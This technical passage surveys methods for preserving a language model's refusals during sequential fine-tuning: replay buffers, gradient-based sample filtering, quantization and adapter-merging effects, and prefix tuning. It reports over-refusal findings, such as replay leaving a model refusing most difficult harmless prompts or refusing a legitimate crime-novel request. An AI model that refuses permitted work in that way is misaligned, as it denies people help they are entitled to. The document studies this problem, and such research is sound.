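An output penalty on protected prompts needs stored inputs and targets to compare the model's outputs with. Replay takes both from a buffer, a small set of old-behavior examples mixed into the new training data. Replay methods differ mainly in whether they train the model on written answers or on the reference model's own outputs.

### Building the buffer

A team protecting an aligned model has four choices to make.

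1. Prompts: as with other protected prompts, the choice is among harmful requests, harmless ones that look sensitive and ordinary questions. (A later section covers choosing general text by its perplexity gap.)
2. Mix: the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts influences how readily the tuned model refuses.
3. Target: the buffer can store a written answer for each prompt, the reference model's logits at every token of that answer, or both.
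4. Share: in the studies below, replay usually supplies 5% to 10% of the training examples.

The share of replay examples in the training data can differ greatly from their weight in the loss. If the program averages the loss over all examples, a 10% share gives replay about a tenth of the weight. If it averages the task and replay losses separately and then adds the two averages, one replay example in a batch of four counts as much as the three task examples together.

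Logits take up far more space than text. For 500 answers of 200 tokens each, storing them in 16-bit precision takes 6.4 GB with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 25.6 GB with one of 128,000. A program that trains a single LoRA adapter can avoid storing them by recomputing them with the adapter switched off. After several adapters have been merged, however, switching off the newest one gives the model with the earlier adapters merged in, which may already have lost some of its refusals, while stored logits still come from the original reference model.

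### Four training rules

Let x be a buffer prompt, y its stored answer, z its stored logits, and h(x) the logits of the model being trained.

**Experience replay (ER)** trains on the stored answers:

L = L_task + β · average of −log p(y | x).

**Dark experience replay (DER)** matches the stored logits:

L = L_task + α · average of ‖h(x) − z‖².

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) introduced DER for image classifiers. DER matches logits because converting them to probabilities loses information. This matters for confident refusals, such as the earlier example with a probability of 0.99 (log-odds of 4.6). If one logit falls by 1, the probability is still 0.97 and the KL divergence is only 0.007, while the squared error is 1. If the logit falls by 4.6, the model refuses half the time, and the KL divergence is about 90 times as large as for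 the smaller fall, while the squared error is 21 times as large. Logit matching therefore resists the early weakening of a refusal more strongly than a KL penalty does. It also penalizes harmless changes, such as adding the same number to every logit, which leaves all probabilities unchanged.

**DER++** uses both extra terms. Buzzega and colleagues collected logits while the network was still learning, so some were unreliable, and the correct labels compensated for that. With an aligned model, the logits come from a finished reference model, so the stored answers are instead used to teach better behavior than the reference model's own.

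**A-GEM**, from Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, uses the buffer only to check each update. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and g_ref the gradient of the loss on a random batch from the buffer. If their inner product is zero or positive, a small step along −g does not raise the buffer loss, and the program uses g as it is. If the inner product is negative, the program removes the conflicting part:

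g̃ = g − (gᵀg_ref / g_refᵀg_ref) g_ref.

For g = (1, −2) and g_ref = (1, 1), the inner product is −1, so the rule replaces g with g̃ = (1.5, −1.5), whose inner product with g_ref is 0. The correction protects only the sampled batch, and only for small steps. As with CWAC's projection, an optimizer such as AdamW can reintroduce the conflict by rescaling the entries of g̃.

A-GEM's predecessor, GEM, kept a separate constraint for each old task, which made it much slower. A-GEM constrains only the average loss over the buffer, so one behavior can get worse if another improves. If the buffer holds both refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts, an update that weakens refusals can still satisfy the constraint by making the helpful answers more likely. Separate constraints for the two groups would prevent this.

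Alssum and colleagues applied A-GEM and DER to their rank-8 LoRA adapter, and both protected refusals far better than EWC, as a later section describes. After training on clean math problems, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.9% with A-GEM and 0.5% with DER. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the rates were 16.6% and 2.3%. Alssum and colleagues point out that gradient projection, which A-GEM uses, is known to struggle when two objectives contradict each other. A-GEM also has no mechanism for undoing damage. It is only meant to keep the next step from making things worse, whereas DER's penalty grows as the logits drift and pulls them back.

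### Task order and plain fine-tuning

ER and DER can use the same prompts and still produce very different models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated the two training signals in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in sequence: completing Python code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and its own rank-16 LoRA adapter on the attention matrices, and they merged each adapter into the model before the next task.

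The runs with replay included the same 500 buffer examples in every task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. The buffer contained only prompts on which the reference model already behaved correctly. The answers came from a public dataset, WildJailbreak, and the logits came from the reference model.

The table shows the ASR on 240 harmful requests after all three tasks, for plain LoRA and for DER++ with both extra terms at full weight (α = β = 1). Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.

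| Task order | Mistral, plain | Mistral, DER++ | Llama, plain | Llama, DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 1.2% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 6.2% | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 8.3% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 2.1% |
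| Average | 68.7% | 7.4% | 33.5% | 1.1% |

Plain fine-tuning made both models less safe in every order, and the attack success rate (ASR) was highest when science questions came last. Llama's ASR right after training on science questions was 10.4% when they were the first task, but averaged 47.7% when they were the last. Testing each task's effect on safety separately would therefore have underestimated the damage from the sequence.

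The damage did not always increase with each task. In the last row, Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% after two tasks to 57.9% after the third. The damage also occurred without varied tasks. Training on three successive batches of code, with a third as much data in total, raised the ASR by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

### Stored answers against stored logits

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran all four combinations of the two signals in three of the six orders. They measured over-refusal on 500 difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard and on XSTest's safe prompts. The table gives averages over the three orders.

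| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral OR-Bench-Hard | Mistral XSTest | Llama ASR | Llama OR-Bench-Hard | Llama XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Plain LoRA | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| ER | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| DER++ | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

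ER nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left Mistral refusing two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. DER kept both models close to their starting points on all three measures, so Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

The loss functions explain much of this difference. Suppose the reference model refuses a buffer prompt with probability 0.8. DER's penalty starts at zero, like a KL penalty. ER's loss starts with a gradient of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 with respect to the refusal logit, so training raises the probability of refusal from the first step until it is close to 1. The model then also refuses more often on prompts outside the buffer, both harmful and harmless.

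Two details of the setup may have worsened ER's over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the task and replay losses separately, so the buffer had far more weight than its 9% share of the examples. The harmful prompts in the buffer were direct requests, while the harmless ones had the elaborate wording of jailbreak attempts. The buffer had no direct, harmless questions on sensitive subjects, the kind XSTest uses to measure over-refusal. A model could therefore fit the buffer by refusing every direct question that sounds dangerous. Alssum and colleagues' safety data avoided this by pairing direct harmful requests with similar-sounding harmless ones that were also direct, but no one has compared the two designs in otherwise equal runs.

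The effects of stored answers and logit matching were not additive in DER++. Adding stored answers lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points with plain LoRA but by 39.6 points with DER. Adding logit matching to ER reduced over-refusal, most clearly on XSTest. With DER++, Llama had a lower ASR than before fine-tuning and no more refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, but its refusals on XSTest roughly doubled. On toxic prompts from OR-Bench, however, its ASR was higher with DER++ (4.7%) than before fine-tuning (4.1%).

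None of this showed in accuracy on the new tasks. Mistral scored between 53.2 and 54.1 on code with all four methods, and the models forgot slightly less of the earlier tasks with replay than without it.

The main contrast between ER and DER held up in several checks. A control run that used the same batches and number of updates as the replay runs, but no replay losses, had about the same ASR as plain LoRA. Three random seeds gave similar results in one task order. Gemma-2-9B-IT, tested in the same order, refused 91.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts after ER and 82.4% after DER, compared with 79.0% before fine-tuning. The experiment did not vary buffer size, rank or loss weights, and used no attacks optimized against the tuned models.

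### SafeLoRA and the refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also applied SafeLoRA, which edits updates after training, to the adapters from the plain runs. With a threshold of τ = 0.5, Llama's ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, while its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both rates moved a little more than halfway back to their values before fine-tuning. SafeLoRA seems to have partly reversed the changes in Llama's behavior, including its greater willingness to answer harmless questions.

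On Mistral, the same threshold gave an ASR of 72.4%, slightly worse than no projection. Raising τ to 1.0, which projects every matrix, reduced the ASR in one task order from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original 52.1%. The experiments did not measure how much the projection reduced task accuracy.

The refusal direction indicated preservation well but safety poorly. On Mistral, its cosine similarity to the original was 0.976 after DER, 0.737 after plain LoRA and 0.718 after ER. The direction therefore rotated about as much in the safest runs as in the least safe ones. Llama's direction also stayed closest to the original after DER (0.995) and rotated more after ER (0.827) than after plain LoRA (0.891).

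The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and counted how many refusals of harmful prompts disappeared. On Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after DER but only 6% after ER, so most of the ER model's refusals did not depend on the extracted direction. They may depend on several directions, or on one that is easier to find at another layer. The test used one layer and 60 prompts, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

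Methods such as ProCon hold the activation's component along this direction fixed, but the result means that a low ASR does not require keeping the direction. A team that monitored only the direction during training would have flagged ER as the run that damaged refusals most.

### Restoring a behavior or preserving it

DER preserves the reference model's behavior, good or bad, while ER teaches what the stored answers contain. DER is the natural choice if the reference model already has an acceptable ASR and over-refusal rate. With DER, Llama kept its low ASR through three rounds of fine-tuning, but it also kept refusing 72% of difficult harmless prompts. If the reference model behaves badly, as Mistral did on harmful requests, training has to supply better answers.

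Filtering the buffer does not make DER correct a model's existing failures. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed every prompt on which the reference model misbehaved, yet DER left Mistral with an ASR of 46.7%. Matching good outputs on the remaining prompts provides no training signal to change the model's behavior on the prompts it already failed.

A team that needs both correction and preservation could handle them in two stages. It would first train the model on corrected answers, adjusting that training until the ASR and the over-refusal rate are both acceptable, and then use the resulting model as the reference for DER during later tasks. This would avoid repeating the correction with every new task, and that repetition may be part of what drives up refusals. The factorial study did not test this sequence.

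### How many examples, and which ones

A small buffer can be enough to keep the attack success rate low. When Alssum and colleagues cut DER's buffer from 250 examples to 50 while training on a partly harmful set of 5,000 examples, the rate rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which training data with about 5% refusals was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

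In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) examined which examples help most. They trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples, using stored answers as in ER. A preliminary test used 50 examples of one kind at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers more than the other three kinds did: safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. The researchers then compared random safety examples with refusals spread evenly over categories of harm. The table shows the ASR on prompts that include jailbreak techniques.

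| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals from all harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Choosing examples carefully helped most when there were about 100 to 150 of them. Beyond that, adding examples mattered more than choosing them well. However, Pham and colleagues found that too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

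Replaying a larger share of harmless prompts can reduce over-refusal. In two task orders on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated DER++ with a buffer of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts instead of 350 and 150. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in the first order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the second, while the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. XSTest refusals fell by less than 2 points, so adding more harmless prompts of the same kind did not solve the problem, and their type may matter as much as their number.

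### Replay without the original data

When the original alignment data are unavailable, the model itself can generate a substitute. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, do this in three steps:

1. Show the original base model two examples of the old task and have it write new ones in the same style.
2. Discard its answers and have the latest fine-tuned model answer the new prompts.
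3. Group the results by similarity and keep examples near the center of each group, so that the buffer is varied but has few oddities.

The first step uses the base model because fine-tuning on specific tasks weakens a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The second step makes the method a form of distillation.

In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained with a rank-8 LoRA adapter on five language tasks in sequence, and its answers were scored by their overlap with correct ones. The average final score was 32.3 without replay. Replaying real examples raised it to 50.2 when the buffer held 1% of each old dataset (20 examples per task) and 50.5 when it held 10%. Replaying examples the model had generated itself raised it to 52.6, close to the 52.8 from training on all tasks at once. To generate these examples, the model still needs a few real or handwritten ones to imitate,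 and here those were 1% of the old data.

To protect refusals over several tasks, a team should generate the replay answers once, before the first task. If the team regenerated them with the latest model after each round, any harmful answers that model had begun to give would enter the buffer as training targets.

*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) applies the same idea to general skills by reconstructing general instruction data from the model and mixing it with the new domain's data. For safety, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the aligned model write sensitive requests and then answer them. They filter out repetitive, garbled or irrelevant requests, check the answers with a separate safety classifier, and replace unsafe answers with refusals. The resulting examples make up 10% of the training data.

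The table compares this buffer with two public safety datasets. It shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over five new tasks and four safety tests.

| Replay data | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.3% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| BeaverTails | 14.0% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| Aegis | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Self-generated (GR-SAP) | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.7% | 13.7% |

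Replaying public safety data can make a model much less safe than using no replay. Fang and colleagues blame low-quality and noisy examples in BeaverTails, which Alssum and colleagues also used as a source of harmful examples to poison their training data. OLMo is the only one of the four models whose original alignment data is public. Replaying that data gave 0.60%, so the self-generated examples worked about as well.

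On Llama, most of the benefit came from correcting unsafe answers. Replaying the model's own requests and answers unfiltered gave 5.9% harmful answers, barely better than no replay. Removing the unsafe answers gave 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals gave 0.58%. GR-SAP therefore restores or improves refusals more than it preserves them, and carries the same risk as ER. In one example that Fang and colleagues present as a failure, Llama agreed to help with a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that request legitimate, and teaching the model to refuse such requests could raise its over-refusal rate, which the experiments did not measure. Accuracy on the new tasks usually fell by less than a point, but Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

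More replay did not always make models safer. After math training, raising the share of self-generated examples from 10% to 30% increased Llama's rate of harmful answers on one jailbreak test from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data introduce noise that blurs the model's safety boundaries. Testing several shares is therefore better than assuming that the largest feasible buffer is best.

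### Filtering the new task's data

An alternative to replay is to leave out the new examples that do the most damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to do this that needs no safety data. For each batch, the method drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. It then computes the length of each remaining example's gradient and trains on those whose gradient length is closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the batch.

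Bach and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Each cell lists the ASR, then the average score on the last three tasks, both averaged over checkpoints.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% / 59.1% | 44.2% / 46.5% | 16.6% / 54.2% |
| A random fifth | 31.1% / 58.9% | 31.9% / 46.8% | 11.8% / 55.0% |
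| The selected fifth | 10.2% / 60.9% | 18.3% / 46.4% | 6.0% / 58.1% |

Training on less data explains only part of the improvement, since models trained on a random fifth of the data were less safe than those trained on the selected fifth, with similar or lower task scores. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered the attack success rate further, to 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but also lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

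Bach and colleagues suggest that examples with large gradients push the model back toward its state before alignment. The answers in the large-gradient examples they inspected averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. Many were requests for a category or a short fact, which an aligned chat model would normally answer at length. The harm therefore seems to come more from a mismatch in format than from the subject matter.

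This complicates the earlier guess that sentiment labels did so little damage in Alssum and colleagues' experiment because the answers were short. Bach and colleagues judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, so removing short-answer examples could lower the measured ASR partly by preventing the false alarms on one-letter answers that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. But false alarms cannot explain the whole benefit, because TruthfulQA scores, which do not depend on that classifier, also rose, from 38.2% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B.

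Task order again had a large effect. On Llama, the ASR with the selected fifth was 18.3% in the original order but 1.0% and 0.8% in two other orders. In one of those, a random fifth gave 7.8%, so changing the order lowered the ASR more than selecting examples had in the original order.

The method makes training take about 1.5 times as long. It doesn't use protected prompts, so it cannot detect whether refusals are weakening. The experiments used only harmless training data. A harmful example with an ordinary answer length and a gradient near the median would pass the filter. Replay could cover that case, because the loss on the replay buffer rises when such examples begin to change the model's refusals.

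## Adjusting the methods for QLoRA and prefix tuning

The calculations so far are mostly for a LoRA adapter on a 16-bit model. QLoRA uses the same update, ΔW = BA, but adds it to rounded weights, which changes the reference point of every constraint. Prefix tuning has no ΔW, so a weight penalty has no reference point.

### The quantized reference model

Let W₀ be an original weight matrix and Ŵ₀ the matrix that the program reconstructs from the 4-bit copy. They differ by the rounding error E = Ŵ₀ − W₀. A QLoRA layer computes

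y = Ŵ₀h + BAh,

so switching the adapter off gives the quantized model, which may refuse different requests from the 16-bit model that the developer tested. A KL penalty toward the adapter-off model preserves the quantized model's behavior, flaws included.

Suppose the 16-bit model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99 and its 4-bit copy refuses with probability 0.95. If the 4-bit copy is the teacher, the penalty and its gradient start at zero, and the penalty discourages moves away from 0.95. If the 16-bit model is the teacher, the penalty's gradient with respect to the log-odds of refusal starts at 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04, so training raises the probability of refusal from the first step.

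Models vary widely in how much safety they lose when stored in 4-bit precision. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compares eight chat models of under 2 billion parameters in 16-bit precision and in NF4, the 4-bit format QLoRA uses. On 520 harmful requests, NF4 raised harmful compliance by an estimated 2.6 percentage points on average. A keyword detector measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals, so automatic scoring alone would have overstated the damage. The share of requests not refused rose by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B but by only 0.4 in Llama-3.2-1B. The human labels behind the 2.6-point estimate cover only 100 responses, and the two annotators often disagreed.

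The change can also go the other way. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was more likely to continue a harmful answer already begun. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts less often, by 10.3 points, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, and neither did any 8-bit copy. Random weight errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the specific pattern of rounding errors seems to matter. Kaya did not test NF4, and other 4-bit formats did not all change the same model's behavior in the same way.

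General quality scores are a poor way to detect lost refusals after quantization. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample texts to decide how to round the weights. These results don't cover NF4 either, but they are a good reason to measure the attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal on the quantized model before training.

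If the quantized model isn't good enough, a team can run the 16-bit model once on the protected prompts and store its outputs as targets. These take up as much space as the stored logits described under replay, but training needs only the 4-bit model in memory. With an 8-bit base, the adapter-off and adapter-on passes need to run on the same batch. Abbas and colleagues found that the answers of models in the common LLM.int8() format depend on which other inputs are in the batch, so reference outputs can differ between batches even when the weights haven't changed. NF4 did not have this problem.

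### Fisher information without weight gradients

EWC on ΔW needs the gradient for each full-size weight. Ordinary QLoRA code never forms this gradient, but it does compute the two vectors needed for it, the layer input h and output gradient g of each token. A program can capture these vectors as they pass through the layer, sum the products ghᵀ over all tokens of one answer, square each entry of the sum and add the result to the importance table. Zheng and colleagues' proof that W and ΔW have the same gradient still applies, with Ŵ₀ as the constant.

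For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the temporary sum takes 67 MB in 32-bit precision, and the program can discard it before the next matrix. Computing the sum requires the weight-gradient computation that LoRA normally skips, but only while the program estimates the Fisher information. The permanent importance table is still the bigger obstacle, since it is much larger than the 4-bit model.

The same captured vectors supply the matrices for a Kronecker-factored penalty or a null-space projector. The activations should come from the quantized model, because training runs on that model. A projector built from the 16-bit model's activations would satisfy ΔWh = 0 for slightly different vectors h, so the layer's outputs on the protected inputs could still change slightly.

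In all these methods, the model with ΔW = 0 is the quantized model. To pull the weights toward the original model instead, the penalty would have to apply to E + BA, the full difference from W₀. Training could reduce this difference only slightly, because the rounding errors are spread over thousands of independent directions and BA can cover perhaps 16. The adapter may still be able to restore refusals without restoring the weights, so matching the 16-bit model's outputs is a more promising way to repair the damage from quantization.

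### How merging can erase an adapter

Merging a QLoRA adapter into the base model and requantizing the result to 4 bits rounds every weight a second time, which can erase or distort the adapter's updates. For example, on a grid with steps of 0.1, adding an update of 0.03 to a weight of 0.30 gives 0.33, which rounds back to 0.30, so the update is lost. An update of 0.06 gives 0.36, which rounds to 0.40, so the update grows by two thirds.

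*Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences on Llama-3.1-8B in NVFP4, a 4-bit format with a scale for every 16 weights. The table gives accuracy on three text-classification tasks and on Spider, where the model writes database queries.

| Task | Base model | Adapter kept separate | Merged and rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 49.2% | 93.0% | 55.6% |
| AG News | 76.3% | 93.7% | 80.4% |
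| CLINC150 | 60.1% | 97.7% | 68.4% |
| Spider | 62.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |

Merging removed most of what the adapter had learned. The base weights already lie on the 4-bit grid, so rounding the base plus a small update to the closest 4-bit values usually gives back the base. This was true of 99.4% of 140,000 sampled blocks of weights, so searching harder for the closest rounding doesn't help. GPTQ, which uses sample texts to compensate for rounding errors, did preserve the adapter, scoring 91.5% on Banking77. On two larger models in another 4-bit format, MXFP4, simple rounding lowered scores by at most 3.6 points. Further tests by Li and colleagues suggest that this smaller loss is due to the rounding rule, not the format.

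NF4 should carry the same risk, since its base weights also lie on a grid, but Li and colleagues did not test it. They also measured only task accuracy. If rounding erases a math adapter, the model's refusals may return to the base model's level, and a safety test alone would make the failed merge look successful. Erasing a safety adapter also removes the refusals it taught. GPTQ's good task scores don't show that refusals survive, since some of Kadadekar's largest losses of refusals came from GPTQ models.

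The closest evidence on removing unwanted behavior comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular texts. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that quantization can restore up to 83% of unlearned information. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) argue that LoRA updates survive quantization better than full fine-tuning updates because LoRA permits higher learning rates, and so larger changes to individual weights. They merged adapters into Llama-2-7B and then rounded the weights to 4 bits. With one unlearning method, the model's score on related material it was supposed to keep fell from 59.7 to 58.1 for LoRA and from 60.1 to 50.2 for full fine-tuning. But the fully fine-tuned models recovered almost none of the forgotten text after quantization, so the results show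 that LoRA can preserve useful knowledge better but provide little evidence on whether it prevents erased behavior from returning.

Low learning rates and weight penalties protect old behavior partly by keeping ΔW small, but rounding erases small updates most easily. A team that plans to merge the adapter into a 4-bit model therefore has to consider both forgetting and rounding when choosing training settings.

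### Merging in 16 bits also rounds

Merging into a 16-bit copy avoids most, but not all, of this damage. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) trained a deliberately small LoRA update for a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Merging in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, preserved 34% of the update's overall size (its norm). Merging into the vendor's release, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, preserved 7% overall and nothing in the 4-bit layers. Ordinary LoRA updates are often larger, so a larger share of them should survive.

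Rounding also changes the update's direction. In the BF16 merge, the cosine similarity between the trained update and the update left after rounding was only about 0.26. This can break a null-space constraint. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a row of the base matrix is (0.3, 0.3), the protected activation is (1, 2), and the update is (0.06, −0.03). The update satisfies the constraint because 0.06 × 1 − 0.03 × 2 = 0. After merging, the row becomes (0.36, 0.27), which rounds to (0.4, 0.3). The remaining update, (0.1, 0), changes the output on the protected activation by 0.1.

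Sandha and colleagues' remedy is to round W + BA at every training step and compute the loss with the rounded weights. The backward pass ignores the rounding, so B and A still receive ordinary gradients. Training then optimizes the part of the update that survives rounding, though it doesn't make that part larger. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, the 16-bit model improved from 60.7% to 69.1%. A standard LoRA adapter trained on the same data lost most of its gain after merging.

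The training loss also includes a penalty that keeps the probabilities of the model's reasoning text close to those of the adapter-off model, while the model learns actions, such as tool calls, from examples. The penalty uses the average change over a whole reasoning trace because rounding and other numerical effects can move single tokens by tenths of a nat without a real change in behavior. But opposite changes within a trace cancel out. For refusals, where one early token can decide the answer, averaging over the whole answer could hide a change in that token.

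### Ways to deploy a QLoRA adapter

A team has several options, and the first comes closest to the model it trained:

- Keep the adapter separate. The base stays in 4 bits and no second rounding occurs. In one test, Li and colleagues found that this made reading the prompt 5.6% slower and writing the answer 24% slower than with a merged model.
- Merge into a 16-bit copy of Ŵ₀. This takes about four times the memory of the 4-bit model. Merging into the original W₀ instead produces a model that training never ran. If a weight was 0.32 originally, 0.30 after quantization and the adapter adds 0.03, training used 0.33 but the merged model would use 0.35.
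- Train for a 4-bit merge. Li and colleagues' method changes only the scale of each block of weights and leaves the 4-bit codes alone, so merging loses nothing. *QA-LoRA* (2023) achieves an exact merge by adding the adapter to the offsets that some formats store with each group of weights. NF4 stores no such offsets.

Some methods also repair safety at this stage. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches an already quantized model. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety while quantizing the model after fine-tuning, which took less than 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. But none of the merging studies above measured refusals before and after an adapter was merged and rounded, so the team has to repeat all four baseline measurements on the exact file it will deploy.

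### Replay at 16, 8 and 4 bits

In *When Less is More* (December 2025), Zhang, Ruia and colleagues tested how precision affects replay. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, with the base model in 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit NF4 precision. The model learned eight language-understanding datasets, then GSM8K math problems, then Python code, with one pass over each. During the second and third stages, the training data also included between 0% and 20% of the earlier examples.

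The 16-bit model scored highest right after the first stage, at 74.4%, but without replay it lost roughly 30 points on those datasets by the end. The quantized models kept more, especially the 4-bit model. Replaying just 0.1% of the old data raised the language-understanding score after math training from 45% to 65% at all three precisions. With 20% replay, the gap nearly closed, with the 4-bit model at 79.0% and the 16-bit model at 77.9%. The 4-bit model also learned code better, solving 40% of the test problems compared with 20% for the 16-bit model.

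Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that quantization noise acts as a regularizer and keeps the model from fitting the new task too closely. This explanation also needs a more specific mechanism, because the rounding error in a frozen 4-bit base is the same at every training step, while regularizers such as dropout use fresh random noise. Kaya's control, which adds shuffled rounding errors to a 16-bit base and checks whether it also forgets less, would be a good test.

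The paper gives inconsistent advice on how much replay to use. Its abstract says quantized models need less than 16-bit ones, while its conclusion says 16-bit models need very little and heavily quantized ones depend strongly on buffer size. Each setting was run only once, and the tests did not include refusals. The most useful finding is that a very small buffer helps at every precision, which is consistent with the replay studies on safety. The ranking of precisions is too uncertain to justify choosing 4-bit quantization as protection against forgetting.

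### How a prefix changes attention

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) shows in a short derivation that a prefix mixes each attention head's original output with a new contribution.

Take one head and one query q. Each text token j has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and each prefix position i has a trainable key pᵢ and value uᵢ, all with d entries. Let

eⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) and fᵢ = exp(q·pᵢ/√d).

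Without the prefix, the head's output is the weighted average

o_old = Σ eⱼvⱼ / Σ eⱼ.

With the prefix, the average runs over both sets:

o = (Σ eⱼvⱼ + Σ fᵢuᵢ) / (Σ eⱼ + Σ fᵢ).

Now let s = Σ fᵢ / (Σ eⱼ + Σ fᵢ), the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and let o_prefix = Σ fᵢuᵢ / Σ fᵢ. Then

o = (1 − s) o_old + s o_prefix.

The prefix therefore changes the output by s(o_prefix − o_old). This is exact for a fixed query and fixed text keys and values. In later layers, those inputs usually change too, because earlier layers have their own prefixes.

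### Why zero is not the old model

A LoRA update of zero gives the reference model, but setting all prefix parameters to zero does not. A zero key has a score of zero with every query, and exp(0) = 1, so each prefix position still receives attention. Because the prefix values are also zero, this attention shrinks the output. If the prefix has 10 positions and a query can attend to 90 text tokens whose scores are also zero, the prefix receives 10/100 of the attention and the output shrinks to 90% of what it was without the prefix. The first text token can attend only to itself and the prefix, so the prefix receives 10/11 of its attention and its output shrinks to 9%. The size of the disturbance also depends on the text scores. If all 90 were 2, the prefix would receive only 1.5% of the attention.

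For s to be zero for every query, each prefix key would need a score of minus infinity with every query. No finite key can score that low, and a key with a very negative score for q has a very positive score for −q. The reference model has no prefix, so in general no setting of the prefix parameters reproduces it.

A penalty that pulls the prefix toward zero or toward a random starting point doesn't pull the model toward its old behavior. Li and Liang found that initializing the prefix with the activations of real words worked much better than using random values when training data were scarce. That starting point can serve as an approximate anchor, because it is equivalent to running the reference model with a few extra words in front of the text. If refusals are intact with those words in place, a penalty toward the starting point helps preserve them, though the behavior it pulls toward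 is still not the model's behavior without a prefix.

One variant does have an exact anchor. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes LLaMA-Adapter, which computes attention to the text and to the prefix separately and adds them:

o = o_old + tanh(g) o_prefix.

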